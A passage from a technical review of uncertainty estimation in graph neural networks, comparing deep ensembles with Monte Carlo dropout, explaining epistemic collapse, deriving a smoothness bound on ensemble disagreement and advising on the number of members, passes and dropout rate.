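In the original method, members differ in their initial weights and the order in which they see the training examples. On a small graph, usually only the initial weights differ. Kipf and Welling's GCN processes the whole graph at every step, so there is no order to shuffle. Dropout during training would add some randomness, but Vieira and colleagues trained their CiteSeer and Cora GCNs without it. Everything else is the same for every member, including the labels, features, edges and mixing weights in Â. If a citation is missing from the data or a label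 is wrong, all the members train on the same mistake, so it won't necessarily make them disagree.

Bagging, an older way to make members differ, trains each one on a random sample of the training examples, drawn with replacement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their ensembles worse. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks usually benefit from more data. On Cora, each member would train on about 88 of the 140 labels.

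### Bayesian and non-Bayesian readings

A Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior distribution of the weights, whereas ordinary training puts all the probability on one weight setting. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) argues that a deep ensemble is an effective approximation to the Bayesian average, because there are usually many weight settings that fit the data well but represent different solutions. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) adds that people have mistaken ensembles for a competitor to Bayesian methods.

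Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian method. They argued that Bayesian model averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and gradually selects it, whereas an ensemble combines the models into a more powerful one, which should work better if none of them is true. Bayesian averaging shifts weight towards the models that best explain the labels, while a deep ensemble gives each of its M members a weight of 1/M, however many labels there are.

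A deep ensemble is useful only if its members give different predictions where the labels do not settle the answer. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) checked this for image classifiers. Two separately trained networks had almost unrelated weights and predicted different labels so often that they had evidently learned different functions. Networks sampled around a single trained solution, for instance by dropout, made predictions close to that solution's.

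A poor network can easily disagree with a good one, so Fort and colleagues divided the rate of disagreement by the sampled network's error rate. Separately trained networks still combined accuracy and diversity better than dropout samples did. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2023) repeats the standard view that Monte Carlo dropout is commonly inferior to deep ensembles because its predictions depend on one another and lack diversity. But the advantage that Fort and colleagues measured grew with the difficulty of the dataset and the power of the network, and a two-layer GCN on a citation graph is a weak network on an easy dataset.

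### What averaging guarantees

Averaging class probabilities cannot give a worse NLL than the members have on average. Let y be a node's true class and pₘ(y) the probability that member m assigns to it. The function −log is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so Jensen's inequality gives

−log( (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y) ) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ −log pₘ(y)

The left side is the ensemble's loss on the node, and the right side is the average loss of its members. Suppose two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their losses are 0.105 and 0.693, with a mean of 0.399. The averaged probability is 0.7 and its loss is 0.357. The difference of 0.043 is called Jensen's gap. Over a whole test set,

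ensemble NLL = average member NLL − average Jensen's gap

The gap is zero exactly when all members give the true class the same probability. It is only a partial measure of disagreement because it does not depend on how the members divide the remaining probability among the wrong classes. The gap is closely related to mutual information. If a node's label followed the distribution p̄, the expected gap would be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of p̄ from the individual predictions. Mutual information is the same average with the two distributions swapped.

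The inequality compares the ensemble with its average member, so the best member may still have a lower NLL. It also doesn't guarantee better accuracy or calibration. The entropy of p̄ is at least as high as the average entropy of the members, so averaging tends to lower confidence. This helps if the members are over-confident, but GNNs are often under-confident, and averaging then makes the under-confidence worse.

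### A benchmark of graph ensembles

Vieira and colleagues compared ensembles of five GNNs with single GNNs on eight datasets and repeated each experiment ten times. The citation networks CiteSeer and Cora and the larger, more recent Tolokers2 are for node classification. On Artnetviews, Chameleon and the road network PEMS, the GNNs predict a number for each node. The other two datasets consist of molecules, and the GNNs predict one class or number for each molecule.

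The experiments used a standard architecture for each dataset, with GCNs on five of the eight, attention networks (which learn how much weight to give each neighbour) on Tolokers2 and Chameleon, and another message-passing network on MolHIV. The table shows averages over ten runs for every dataset except PEMS. In the last three rows, the final two columns give root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better.

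| Dataset | Prediction | NLL, single | NLL, ensemble | Accuracy or RMSE, single | Accuracy or RMSE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Class of a node | 0.929 | 0.929 | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| Cora | Class of a node | 0.612 | 0.600 | 80.6% | 80.8% |
| Tolokers2 | Class of a node | 0.371 | 0.367 | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| MolHIV | Class of a molecule | 0.115 | 0.112 | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Artnetviews | Number for a node | 0.993 | 0.958 | 1.113 | 1.086 |
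| Chameleon | Number for a node | 0.868 | 0.749 | 1.215 | 1.132 |
| QM9 (5% sample) | Number for a molecule | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.384 | 0.362 |

The exponential of the difference in NLL is the factor by which the ensemble raises the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the true labels. For Tolokers2 it is exp(0.371 − 0.367), or 1.004, a gain of 0.4%. The gain was about 1% on Cora and below 1% on the other classification datasets. Vieira and colleagues cite studies, mostly of image classifiers, in which it was roughly 20%. In regression the gains were typically about 5%. The largest was about 14%, on Chameleon, but its confidence interval was wide. Ensembles of ten members gave almost the same results.

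Ensembling hardly changed calibration in classification. On CiteSeer, the ECE was 0.142 for a single GCN and 0.141 for the ensemble. In regression, calibration sometimes got worse. On Chameleon, the corresponding calibration error rose from 0.137 to 0.266 even though the NLL improved.

The ten runs used the same data splits, so the variation between them reflects the initial weights and batching but not the choice of labelled nodes. The 20% figure comes from other people's experiments, with different networks and much larger training sets. It shows what readers of the ensemble literature might expect, but it does not provide a controlled comparison of graphs with images.

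Vieira and colleagues then looked for the source of the small gains. In regression, each member predicts a mean and a variance, so they combined the ensemble's averaged mean with the variance from a single member. On Artnetviews and QM9, this hybrid had almost the same NLL as the full ensemble. The gains there therefore came from slightly more accurate point predictions, and disagreement between members contributed almost nothing. This was less clear on Chameleon.

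In classification, the mean and the uncertainty are not separate outputs, so the paper measured Jensen's gap instead. It was close to zero on every dataset. NLL varied more between initialisations than averaging improved it, and the best single networks sometimes matched or beat the ensemble. The paper suggests training several networks and keeping the one that does best on validation nodes, which might retain most of the benefit while running only one network at prediction time. That would be a sensible way to get a good classifier, but there would be no disagreement between networks from which to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

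Finally, they computed the entropy decomposition. Mutual information rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum (the logarithm of the number of classes) and was usually near zero, while the aleatoric part was much larger. They call this *epistemic collapse*. Networks with independent initial weights converge to such similar predictions that the ensemble has almost no epistemic uncertainty.

### When agreement is a fault

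Good networks should agree when the labels determine the answer, and a low epistemic score is then correct. Showing that GNN ensembles agree too much therefore requires cases where their uncertainty should be higher, and Vieira and colleagues offer two.

One is PEMS, where the task is to infer traffic speeds across a road network from measurements at some of its nodes. The nodes have no informative features, so the GNNs receive the known speeds as inputs. The trivial baseline predicts the same normal distribution at every node, with the mean and variance of the training labels.

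| Method on PEMS | NLL | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial baseline | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single GCN | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five GCNs | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian GCN | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The GCNs predicted speeds better than the trivial baseline but had a much worse NLL because they were over-confident. An ensemble could correct this if its members disagreed far from the measurements, but the ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at nodes whose speeds were known. The Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby nodes have similar values, became less certain with distance from the measurements, as it should.

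PEMS is hard for GNNs and easy for the Gaussian process because traffic speed varies smoothly along roads and the nodes have no features to learn from. Most of the ensemble's failure also comes from its members' own variance estimates, which are far too small. The Bayesian GCN, which learns a distribution over its weights, had a result that suggests a GCN can do better. But its lead over the trivial baseline is only 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across runs, and it had 50 hidden units rather than 100. It is safer to conclude only that it was much less over-confident than the ensemble, without claiming that its uncertainty estimates were good.

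In the other test, Vieira and colleagues trained the networks on the nodes with the lowest clustering coefficients and tested them on those with the highest. This coefficient is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are themselves linked, and Bazhenov and colleagues had proposed splitting graphs by it. Predictions became much worse. On Tolokers2, the ensemble's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks the positive nodes, fell from 0.617 to 0.474. Yet the members still made their mistakes on the same nodes, and the ensemble's gain in likelihood over a single network stayed below 1% on Tolokers2 and below 3% on Artnetviews.

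Bazhenov and colleagues reverse the split, training on dense neighbourhoods and testing on sparse ones. Many of their test nodes have only one neighbour. That version might have produced more disagreement among ensemble members and would be worth running.

Both tests use NLL, so they show that the members disagreed too little to improve the averaged probabilities. They do not show that the epistemic score ranks nodes badly. *Credal Graph Neural Networks* describes an ordinary ensemble as the best of its conventional baselines at detecting left-out classes. This result is compatible with epistemic collapse because detection is measured by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

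### Different weights, similar functions

Vieira and colleagues found that members made similar predictions even though training had given them quite different weights. They tested this with a model soup, a single network whose weights are the averages of the members' weights. If the members were close together in weight space, the soup should do at least as well as one of them, but it generally did worse. In classification, the best soup was less accurate than the worst single network, and in regression its point predictions were about as bad as the trivial baseline's.

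This is weaker evidence about the learned functions than it may appear, because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. Suppose one network has a hidden unit that responds to the word "neural" and adds 1 to a class score, and another that responds to "protein" and subtracts 1. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order. The two networks compute the same function, but averaging their weights makes both hidden units respond equally to both words and sets both output weights to (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the soup gives every paper a score of zero. We would therefore expect a soup to fail even if every member had learned the same function, and the evidence that they learned similar functions comes from their predictions.

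Other kinds of model can lose epistemic uncertainty too. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) built ensembles whose members were smaller ensembles. As these sub-ensembles grew from 1 network to 64, their averages disagreed less. The paper suggests that a very wide network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones, so several wide networks would agree for the same reason. Width is unlikely to be the main cause of agreement on CiteSeer and Cora, where the GCNs had only 20 hidden units.

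Easy optimisation is a more plausible alternative explanation for the agreement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues rely on random initialisation because a deep network's loss has many local minima. A strictly convex loss has only one minimum, which successful training reaches from any starting point. The loss of a small GCN with weight decay is not convex, but it may be close enough that most starting points lead to much the same predictions. Training ensembles of equally small networks on the same node features without the edges could separate this possibility from an effect of the graph. Vieira and colleagues made such a comparison in a simulation but not on their benchmark datasets.

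### A bound on disagreement

For node-level tasks, Vieira and colleagues attribute the members' agreement to the smoothing effect of message passing. Training fixes the predictions at the labelled nodes, and message passing tends to make each node's prediction similar to its neighbours', which limits how much the members can differ.

They measure smoothness by the Dirichlet energy. If a network gives node i the value fᵢ, such as the probability of one class, then

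E(f) = Σ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all edges. The energy is low when neighbours have similar values.

Consider three nodes in a row. The left node has label 0, the right node has label 1, and the middle one is unlabelled. Every member fits the two labels exactly, so members can differ only in the middle value, f. The energy is

f² + (1 − f)² = 0.5 + 2(f − 0.5)²

The energy has a minimum of 0.5, at f = 0.5. If the members' energy averages at most 0.6, then 2(f − 0.5)² averages at most 0.1, so the variance of f is at most 0.05. The members could reach this limit if half of them predicted about 0.28 and the other half about 0.72, but they could not split evenly between 0 and 1, because their average energy would then be 1.

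The general bound has the same form. If all members fit the labels exactly,

V ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

- V is the variance of the predictions between members, summed over all nodes.
- ρ is the energy budget, an upper limit on the members' average energy (0.6 in the example).
- E_min is the lowest energy of any set of values that matches the labels (0.5).
- λ, the grounded eigenvalue, measures how firmly the edges tie the unlabelled nodes to the labelled ones (2).

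λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian after deleting the rows and columns of the labelled nodes. The Laplacian is a matrix with each node's number of edges on the diagonal and −1 for each pair of linked nodes. In the example, only the middle node's diagonal entry is left. That node has two edges, so λ = 2 and the bound is (0.6 − 0.5)/2 = 0.05, as before.

The proof splits the members' average energy into the energy of their mean prediction and the average energy of their deviations from that mean. The mean prediction fits the labels, so its energy is at least E_min, and the deviations' average energy is therefore at most ρ − E_min. Since the deviations are zero at every labelled node, their energy is also at least λ times the sum of their squares. Dividing by λ gives the bound. A more general version covers several classes and allows for training errors, which loosen the bound.

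The bound is looser when labels are sparser. With nine unlabelled nodes between the two ends instead of one, E_min is 0.1 and λ is 0.098. The same spare energy of 0.1 then allows a total variance of about 1.02, or 0.11 per node. With 99, the limit is more than 1 per node, which is no restriction because the variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25. The theorem also requires at least one labelled node in every connected part of the graph, and a sparsely labelled citation network may not meet this condition.

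The other unknown is ρ. Vieira and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Cai and Wang that the energy of a GCN's node representations after l layers is at most a constant times (sλ̄)ˡ, where λ̄ depends on the graph and is below 1, and s depends on the size of the learned weights. The energy therefore shrinks with depth unless training makes the weights large enough to compensate. In a simulation on a path of 100 nodes, networks that ignored the edges disagreed widely between the labelled nodes, GCNs disagreed less, and deeper GCNs barely disagreed. The simulation supports the mechanism but doesn't establish that ρ is small on real graphs.

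### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits how much members can disagree but does not determine how much they will, because it ignores how training moves the weights from their initial to their final values. This matters on PEMS, where the Bayesian GCN was much less over-confident than the ensemble even though message passing smooths its predictions too. Vieira and colleagues propose that the ensemble's members settle at separate optima that compute nearly the same function, while the Bayesian GCN samples weights around an optimum and so spreads its predictions further within the limit.

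The proof doesn't depend on why the predictions differ, so the same inequality holds for the forward passes of a dropout GCN, provided that they fit the labels and have a similar energy budget. If smoothing is the main obstacle, replacing an ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout won't remove it, though the dropout predictions may differ more within the limit set by the inequality.

On heterophilic graphs, the bound can be looser. Suppose both ends of the earlier three-node path have the label 0, but the middle node's true class is 1. A flat prediction of 0 fits both labels, so E_min is 0. A member that predicts 1 for the middle node has an energy of 2. If half the members do so and the rest predict 0, the average energy is 1, the bound is 0.5, and the actual variance is 0.25. The members disagree because only some of them have learned that neighbours tend to differ.

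But if every member predicts 1, the average energy is 2 and the bound rises to 1, while the actual variance is zero. Heterophily therefore allows members to disagree but doesn't make it likely. They disagree when some capture the pattern and others miss it. Vieira and colleagues make the same qualification. Their evidence is that Chameleon, a heterophilic graph, had the largest likelihood gain and the highest ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty among the regression datasets. That is only one graph, and its networks, unlike most of the others, used attention and a higher dropout rate during training.

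### Graph tasks where ensembles help

Gains were larger in other experiments. Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, tested classifiers of whole graphs under distribution shift. In one set of experiments, they turned images of handwritten digits into graphs whose nodes are small patches of the image, trained the networks on upright digits, and tested them on rotated ones. In another set, the digits were coloured, and the colours changed between training and testing.

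| Test | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 10°, message passing | 91.8% | 94.3% | 0.059 | 0.038 |
| Rotation by 40°, message passing | 67.9% | 73.1% | 0.245 | 0.185 |
| Rotation by 40°, graph transformer | 68.8% | 75.0% | 0.273 | 0.195 |
| New colours, message passing | 34.8% | 39.7% | 0.551 | 0.423 |

The graph transformer combines message passing with attention between all pairs of nodes. The paper uses three benchmark datasets, each with two kinds of shift. In all six cases, an ordinary ensemble had higher accuracy and lower ECE than a single network, though some of the differences were tiny.

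The choice of metric cannot explain why these results are better than those of Vieira and colleagues. Both papers report accuracy and ECE, and on CiteSeer neither metric changed by more than 0.1 percentage points. Architecture doesn't seem to be the main reason either, since the networks in three of the four rows above use only message passing. If message passing always made members agree, averaging them could not have raised accuracy by five points.

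The task is a more plausible explanation. In graph classification, each input is a separate graph, so a test input has no edges to labelled examples, and the bound on disagreement between nodes does not apply. However, Vieira and colleagues found only small gains on their two molecular datasets, which are also graph-level tasks. The digit graphs also come from images, and their shift was more severe than any in the molecular experiments. The two papers do not establish whether the images or the shift made the difference.

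If a classifier is over-confident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so we can roughly estimate how much of the better calibration came from better accuracy. Under that assumption, the message-passing network in the second row had a mean confidence of 92.4% alone and 91.6% as an ensemble. Its confidence hardly changed, so the ECE fell mainly because accuracy rose. Vieira and colleagues found something similar in regression. With new colours, however, mean confidence fell from about 90% to 82%, so lower confidence also improved calibration.

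Trivedi and colleagues also test node classification under shift, on versions of Cora and two other graphs, but only for their own method and ordinary single GCNs. Adding deep ensembles to those experiments would be the most direct way to test whether strong shift restores the disagreement between ensemble members that Vieira and colleagues found missing.

### Forcing members to differ

One response to epistemic collapse is to vary more than the initial weights. The extra diversity increases Jensen's gap, but it can also make the members less accurate and so raise their average NLL. Since the ensemble's NLL is that average minus the gap, the ensemble improves only if the gap grows by more than the average rises. If the gap grew by 0.05 and the average rose by 0.07, the ensemble's NLL would rise by 0.02. Disagreement that is equally large at every node would also be useless for ranking the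 nodes.

Vieira and colleagues list methods that include combining different GNN architectures, giving each member a different view of the graph, and making message passing random. Mixing architectures can reveal predictions that depend on one design, and it also raises the energy budget if some members do not smooth over the edges. Different views, such as several plausible sets of edges over the same nodes, show how far a prediction depends on edges that an ordinary ensemble treats as fixed. Meneghini and colleagues go further and train the members on resampled graphs.

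Another approach penalizes members for becoming too similar. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) cites 2021 work by D'Angelo and Fortuin, who applied this penalty, called a repulsive term, to the weights or the predictions. For GNNs, the model-soup result suggests that only the penalty on predictions is likely to help. The members already have different weights, and reordering the hidden units could satisfy a penalty on similar weights.

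During training, Trivedi and colleagues subtract a random vector, called an anchor, from the features or from a hidden representation, and give the network both the difference and the anchor. At prediction time, ten anchors produce ten predictions from a single network. They also build ensembles of such networks. For message passing on digits rotated by 40°, anchoring reduced the ensemble's ECE from 0.185 to 0.114. They describe anchored ensembles as more accurate too, but in their own figures for this test, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 66.2%. By the same rough calculation as before, mean confidence fell further, from about 92% to 78%.

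## How many forward passes and how many ensemble members

Published graph experiments use from five ensemble members to 100 dropout passes. Five or ten predictions are usually enough for a good average, but the estimate of disagreement at each node still has a large random error, which can change the ranking of nodes. The calculations below treat a node's predictions as independent random draws and apply to S dropout passes or, with M in place of S, to M ensemble members.

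### The averaged probabilities

If the probability of a class has standard deviation σ across passes, its average over S passes has a standard error of σ/√S. With σ = 0.1, the standard error is 0.045 for 5 passes, 0.032 for 10 and 0.01 for 100. Errors of this size change the predicted class only at nodes where the top two classes are almost tied.

The NLL settles faster. Let μ be the average probability that an unlimited number of passes would give to the true class. If the spread is small, the expected loss of an average over S passes is about

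−log μ + σ² / (2μ²S)

Compared with a single pass, averaging S passes removes a fraction 1 − 1/S of the loss that averaging could remove. Five passes achieve 80% of the possible reduction, and ten achieve 90%. The remaining possible reduction equals the reduction so far divided by S − 1.

This helps to explain why Vieira and colleagues saw almost the same results with ten members as with five. On Cora, five GCNs lowered the NLL by 0.012. By the formula, ten would lower it by another 0.0015 and an unlimited number by another 0.003. Both differences are too small to see when the standard deviation between repeated runs is 0.008. Any ensemble has these diminishing returns, but GNN members agree so closely that the whole gain is small, including the part from the first five.

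### The size of the disagreement

For a small spread, mutual information is approximately

Σₖ σₖ² / (2p̄ₖ)

where σₖ² is the variance of class k's probability between passes. With only S passes, p̄ comes from the same predictions that one compares with it, so it lies closer to them than the long-run average would. This makes the variance too small, on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/S, and the mutual information shrinks with it. Five passes recover 80% of the true value on average, ten recover 90%, and 100 recover 99%.

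The direction of this bias does not depend on the approximation. The aleatoric part is an average of entropies, so it is correct on average for any S. Total uncertainty is the entropy of p̄, and because entropy is concave, random error in p̄ lowers it on average. The epistemic part is total minus aleatoric uncertainty, so it is too low by the same amount on average.

The factor is also fairly accurate when the spread is large. If each pass gives probability 1 to one of two classes at random, five passes recover 83% of the mutual information and ten recover 92%. The factor fails when passes rarely disagree. If each pass has a 1% chance of switching completely from one class to the other, five passes recover only 44% on average. All five agree 95% of the time, which makes the estimate zero.

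Multiplying an estimate by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of predictions, corrects the usual bias. The correction is worth making when comparing the sizes of estimates from different numbers of predictions, such as a five-member ensemble and 100 dropout passes. It does not fix epistemic collapse in GNN ensembles. Vieira and colleagues found that mutual information rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum with five members, and the correction raises a tenth only to an eighth.

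Random error is the bigger problem. For roughly normal draws, the standard error of a variance estimate from S passes is √(2/(S − 1)) times the true variance, or 71% for 5 passes, 47% for 10 and 14% for 100. The error is larger when the distribution is skewed, as it often is for probabilities near 0 or 1, where most passes bunch together and a few fall far away. If the draws have as long a tail as an exponential distribution, the error at 10 passes is 91%. With more classes, some of the error averages out, but not much if most of the variation is between the two leading classes.

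### The ranking of nodes

The bias multiplies most nodes' mutual information by about the same factor, so it barely changes their ranking or the AUROC. Random error varies from node to node, so it changes both.

If one node has twice the true variance of another, and their draws are normal and independent, five passes put the two nodes in the wrong order 26% of the time. The table also gives an example for a whole graph, in which exact variances would detect unfamiliar nodes with an AUROC of 80%. In this example, the natural logarithms of the true variances are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, familiar and unfamiliar, so about two thirds of the variances in each group are within a factor of 2.7 of the group's median.

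| Passes or members | Mutual information recovered | Relative error of the variance | Two nodes in the wrong order | AUROC (80% with exact variances) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 71% | 26% | 74% |
| 10 | 90% | 47% | 16% | 77% |
| 20 | 95% | 32% | 7% | 79% |
| 100 | 99% | 14% | under 0.1% | 80% |

The loss is greater when the nodes are more alike. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, using five passes would reduce the AUROC from 80% to 67%.

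These figures are too pessimistic if the errors are common to many nodes. An ensemble member that is an outlier on every node, or an unusual dropout mask shared by all nodes, raises many scores together and leaves much of their ranking intact. Separate masks for each node preserve the ranking less well.

Random error cannot explain the poor epistemic scores in earlier sections. Stadler and colleagues used ten dropout passes and got an epistemic AUROC of 71.7% for left-out classes on CoraML. Under the table's assumptions, removing the random error would raise it only to about 74%, still well below the aleatoric score's 81.3%. Zhao and colleagues used 100 passes and also found that the epistemic score was lower than the aleatoric one.

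Random error of this kind pulls the AUROC towards 50% but not past it. In *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, an ordinary ensemble detected left-out classes on the heterophilic graph Chameleon with an AUROC of 74.0% using the aleatoric score and 30.2% using the epistemic score. The second figure is below 50% because the ensemble's members disagreed less about unfamiliar nodes than about familiar ones, so adding members would probably lower it further.

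### Numbers in published studies

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five members as the default for deep ensembles in general, and five remains common on graphs. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2024) used five to classify whole graphs in *Two Birds with One Stone*.

| Study | Dropout passes | Ensemble members | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 100 | – | Fixed setting |
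| Hasanzadeh and colleagues | 20 | – | Used in their uncertainty comparison |
| Stadler and colleagues | 10 | 10 | Tried more passes; fixed the number of members |
| Kong and colleagues | Several | 5 | Fixed setting |
| Vieira and colleagues | – | 5 | Also tried 10 |

Stadler and colleagues report that using more than ten passes brought no visible improvement, but they give no figures and do not name the measure. On most datasets, they averaged results over 100 runs, combining ten data splits with ten initialisations. Averaging reduces the scatter between runs but does not correct the downward bias in the AUROC from using few passes. If they were referring to the AUROC of the epistemic score, their remark is some evidence that this bias was small at ten passes.

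Vieira and colleagues plotted the NLL and the quality of the point predictions as they added members. Both depend on the averaged prediction, which settles quickly, so the curves do not show whether five or ten members are enough to rank nodes reliably by disagreement. Kong and colleagues seem to have used five members because that is the usual number, though they did vary how many typical patterns their own method learns for each class. *Credal Graph Neural Networks* describes ensembles as largely free of hyperparameters. That is fair for the averaged prediction but less so for the epistemic score, whose random error depends on the number of members.

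With a fixed number of trained networks, a larger ensemble also leaves fewer for repeating the experiment. Kong and colleagues used five random initialisations and five-member ensembles, which is presumably why most of their ensemble results have no standard deviation. Ten separate five-member ensembles would have required 50 trained networks. On BBBP, a dataset of about 2,000 molecules, their GCN ensemble had an ECE of 15.0%, compared with 15.5% for Monte Carlo dropout. The dropout result had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the comparison does not show which method is better. The difference is much clearer on Graph-SST2, a dataset of sentences converted to graphs, where the ensemble had an ECE of 9.8% and dropout had 13.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

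### Training, prediction and memory

Stadler and colleagues timed their models mostly on a single NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. The table gives their times for two citation networks, CoraML (2,995 papers) and OGBN Arxiv (169,343 papers). Graph Posterior Network is their evidential model.

| Method | CoraML, training | CoraML, prediction | Arxiv, training | Arxiv, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
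| Single GCN | 47 s | 2.6 ms | 329 s | 61 ms |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 47 s | 24 ms | 329 s | 638 ms |
| Ensemble of 10 | 473 s | 23 ms | 3,294 s | 548 ms |
| Graph Posterior Network | 10 s | 9 ms | 2,393 s | 276 ms |

Ten dropout passes and ten ensemble members take about the same time to predict, but the ensemble takes ten times as long to train. A model that needs only one pass can still be slower than a GCN. Graph Posterior Network needs one pass but evaluates a separate probability density for each class. On Coauthor CS, a network of computer scientists with 15 classes, it took 48 ms to predict, compared with 6 ms for one GCN and 54 ms for the ensemble.

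These times are from 2021 and newer hardware is faster, but the ratios are still informative. One dropout pass on CoraML takes about 2.4 ms, so 100 passes would add a quarter of a second to 47 seconds of training. On Arxiv, they would add about six seconds to five and a half minutes. Training nine more GCNs on CoraML would take as long as roughly 174,000 dropout passes. Somebody who labels a fixed graph once therefore has little reason to stop at ten passes. In a service that repeats its predictions whenever the graph changes, prediction may take up most of the computing time, and an extra pass then adds about as much time as an extra ensemble member.

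Monte Carlo dropout stores one set of weights, while an ensemble of M members stores M sets. The extra storage hardly matters for small GCNs, although *Credal Graph Neural Networks* lists it among the drawbacks of ensembles. A two-layer GCN for CoraML with 64 hidden units has about 185,000 weights, so an ensemble of ten takes up roughly 7 MB.

The predictions can take more space. Arxiv has 40 classes, so one set of probabilities for all its nodes takes 27 MB, and 100 sets take 2.7 GB. There is no need to keep every set, because running totals of the class probabilities and of the entropies are enough to compute total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and they take little more space than a single set.

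### Comparing the methods at equal compute

Comparing ten dropout passes with ten ensemble members equalises the compute used for prediction but gives the ensemble ten times as much training. To give both methods M training runs and M forward passes, one could train M networks with dropout and use them for both. The ensemble averages the predictions of all M networks with dropout off. Monte Carlo dropout runs M passes through the network that does best on validation nodes, which is how Vieira and colleagues suggest choosing a network for ordinary prediction.

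Running the selected network until its ranking stabilizes would also be useful, since ten passes may understate the performance of a method whose extra passes take so little compute. A third option is to run several dropout passes through each ensemble member. The comparison should report how much disagreement arises within members and how much between them, because twenty passes through each of five members are not 100 independent draws.

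The comparison should also include the selected network with dropout off and its scores rescaled by a constant fitted on validation data. Rescaling needs no extra networks or passes. On BBBP, Kong and colleagues found that it reduced a single GCN's ECE from 18.3% to 15.7%, close to the unadjusted ensemble's 15.0%. On Graph-SST2, it reduced the ECE only from 15.1% to 13.3%, still well above the ensemble's 9.8% before rescaling and 8.3% after.

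### Choosing S and M

For Monte Carlo dropout, the most direct check is to repeat the estimate with new masks and see whether it changes.

1. Run two separate batches of 20 passes through the trained network.
2. Compute p̄ and mutual information for every node in each batch.
3. Compare the two batches' NLL on the validation nodes. If only the averaged probabilities matter and the difference is negligible, stop here.
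4. Rank the nodes by mutual information in each batch. Calculate the rank correlation between the batches, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Also count how many of the most uncertain 5% of nodes appear in both.
5. If the rankings differ too much for the intended use, merge the two batches into one, run a new batch of the same size, and repeat from step 2.
6. Once the rankings agree, merge the batches for the final estimate and report the total number of passes.

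In the example behind the first table, the correlation would be about 0.8 between batches of 10, 0.9 between batches of 20 and 0.98 between batches of 100. Reaching 0.95 would take batches of about 40. Step 4 uses no labels, so it can include every unlabelled node in the graph. Agreement shows only that the ranking is repeatable, so a score that consistently ranked familiar nodes as more uncertain than unfamiliar ones would also pass.

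The AUROC for detecting misclassified validation nodes is a useful further check, but S should not be chosen to maximise it, since the highest value may be due to chance. More passes also cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of validation nodes. With 100 errors among 500 nodes, this alone gives an AUROC of 75% a standard error of about three percentage points.

Five members are a sensible start for an ensemble. Dividing the improvement in NLL from one member to five by M − 1 = 4 estimates how much further NLL would improve with unlimited members. If that is too little to matter and the members' disagreement plays no part in the decision, there is no reason to train more. If disagreement does matter, the next step is to train another five and compare the rankings from the two groups. Ten members can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and averaging the correlation over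 many of these splits gives a steadier estimate than a single split.

The correlation between groups of five understates the reliability of all ten together. In the same example, it would be about 0.6 between groups of five and 0.8 between two ensembles of ten. If the ranking is still unstable and training more members would take too much compute, total uncertainty is usually the safer score because it depends on the averaged probabilities, which stabilize with far fewer members.

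## Choosing the dropout rate

The dropout rate p affects how much a GCN overfits during training and how much its forward passes disagree at prediction time. The rate that gives the best classifier may not give the most useful disagreement. For example, a GCN can classify well with p = 0 because weight decay, early stopping and small hidden layers also limit overfitting, but Monte Carlo dropout then produces identical passes.

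### The variance of a single score

Suppose a unit computes a score from K inputs, and write aₖ for input k times its weight. Dropout multiplies each aₖ by either 0 or 1/(1 − p), a random factor with mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p). The score therefore keeps its mean, Σₖ aₖ, and its variance is

V = p/(1 − p) · Σₖ aₖ²

The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.11 at p = 0.1, 1 at p = 0.5 and 4 at p = 0.8. If the weighted inputs are 2, 1 and −1, the mean score is 2 and the sum of squares is 6, so the standard deviation is 0.8, 2.4 and 4.9 at these three rates.

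Under this formula, a paper whose weighted inputs are 3 and −3 has a score of 0, and its predictions vary widely between passes. A paper whose words all have little weight also has a score close to 0, but its predictions barely vary. The training labels provide less information about the second paper, so its epistemic uncertainty should be higher, but the formula makes it lower.

The same variance appears in the training loss. If the label is a number t, the expected squared error under dropout is

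(t − Σₖ aₖ)² + p/(1 − p) · Σₖ aₖ²

The first term is the error without dropout and the second is V, so training penalises the spread that Monte Carlo dropout later measures. Something similar holds for classification. With two classes and a small spread, dropout raises the expected loss at a labelled node by about p̄₁(1 − p̄₁)V/2, where p̄₁ is the averaged probability of the first class. This increase is also approximately the mutual information at the node. Training applies no such penalty at unlabelled nodes, which is one reason to expect more disagreement on nodes unlike the labelled ones.

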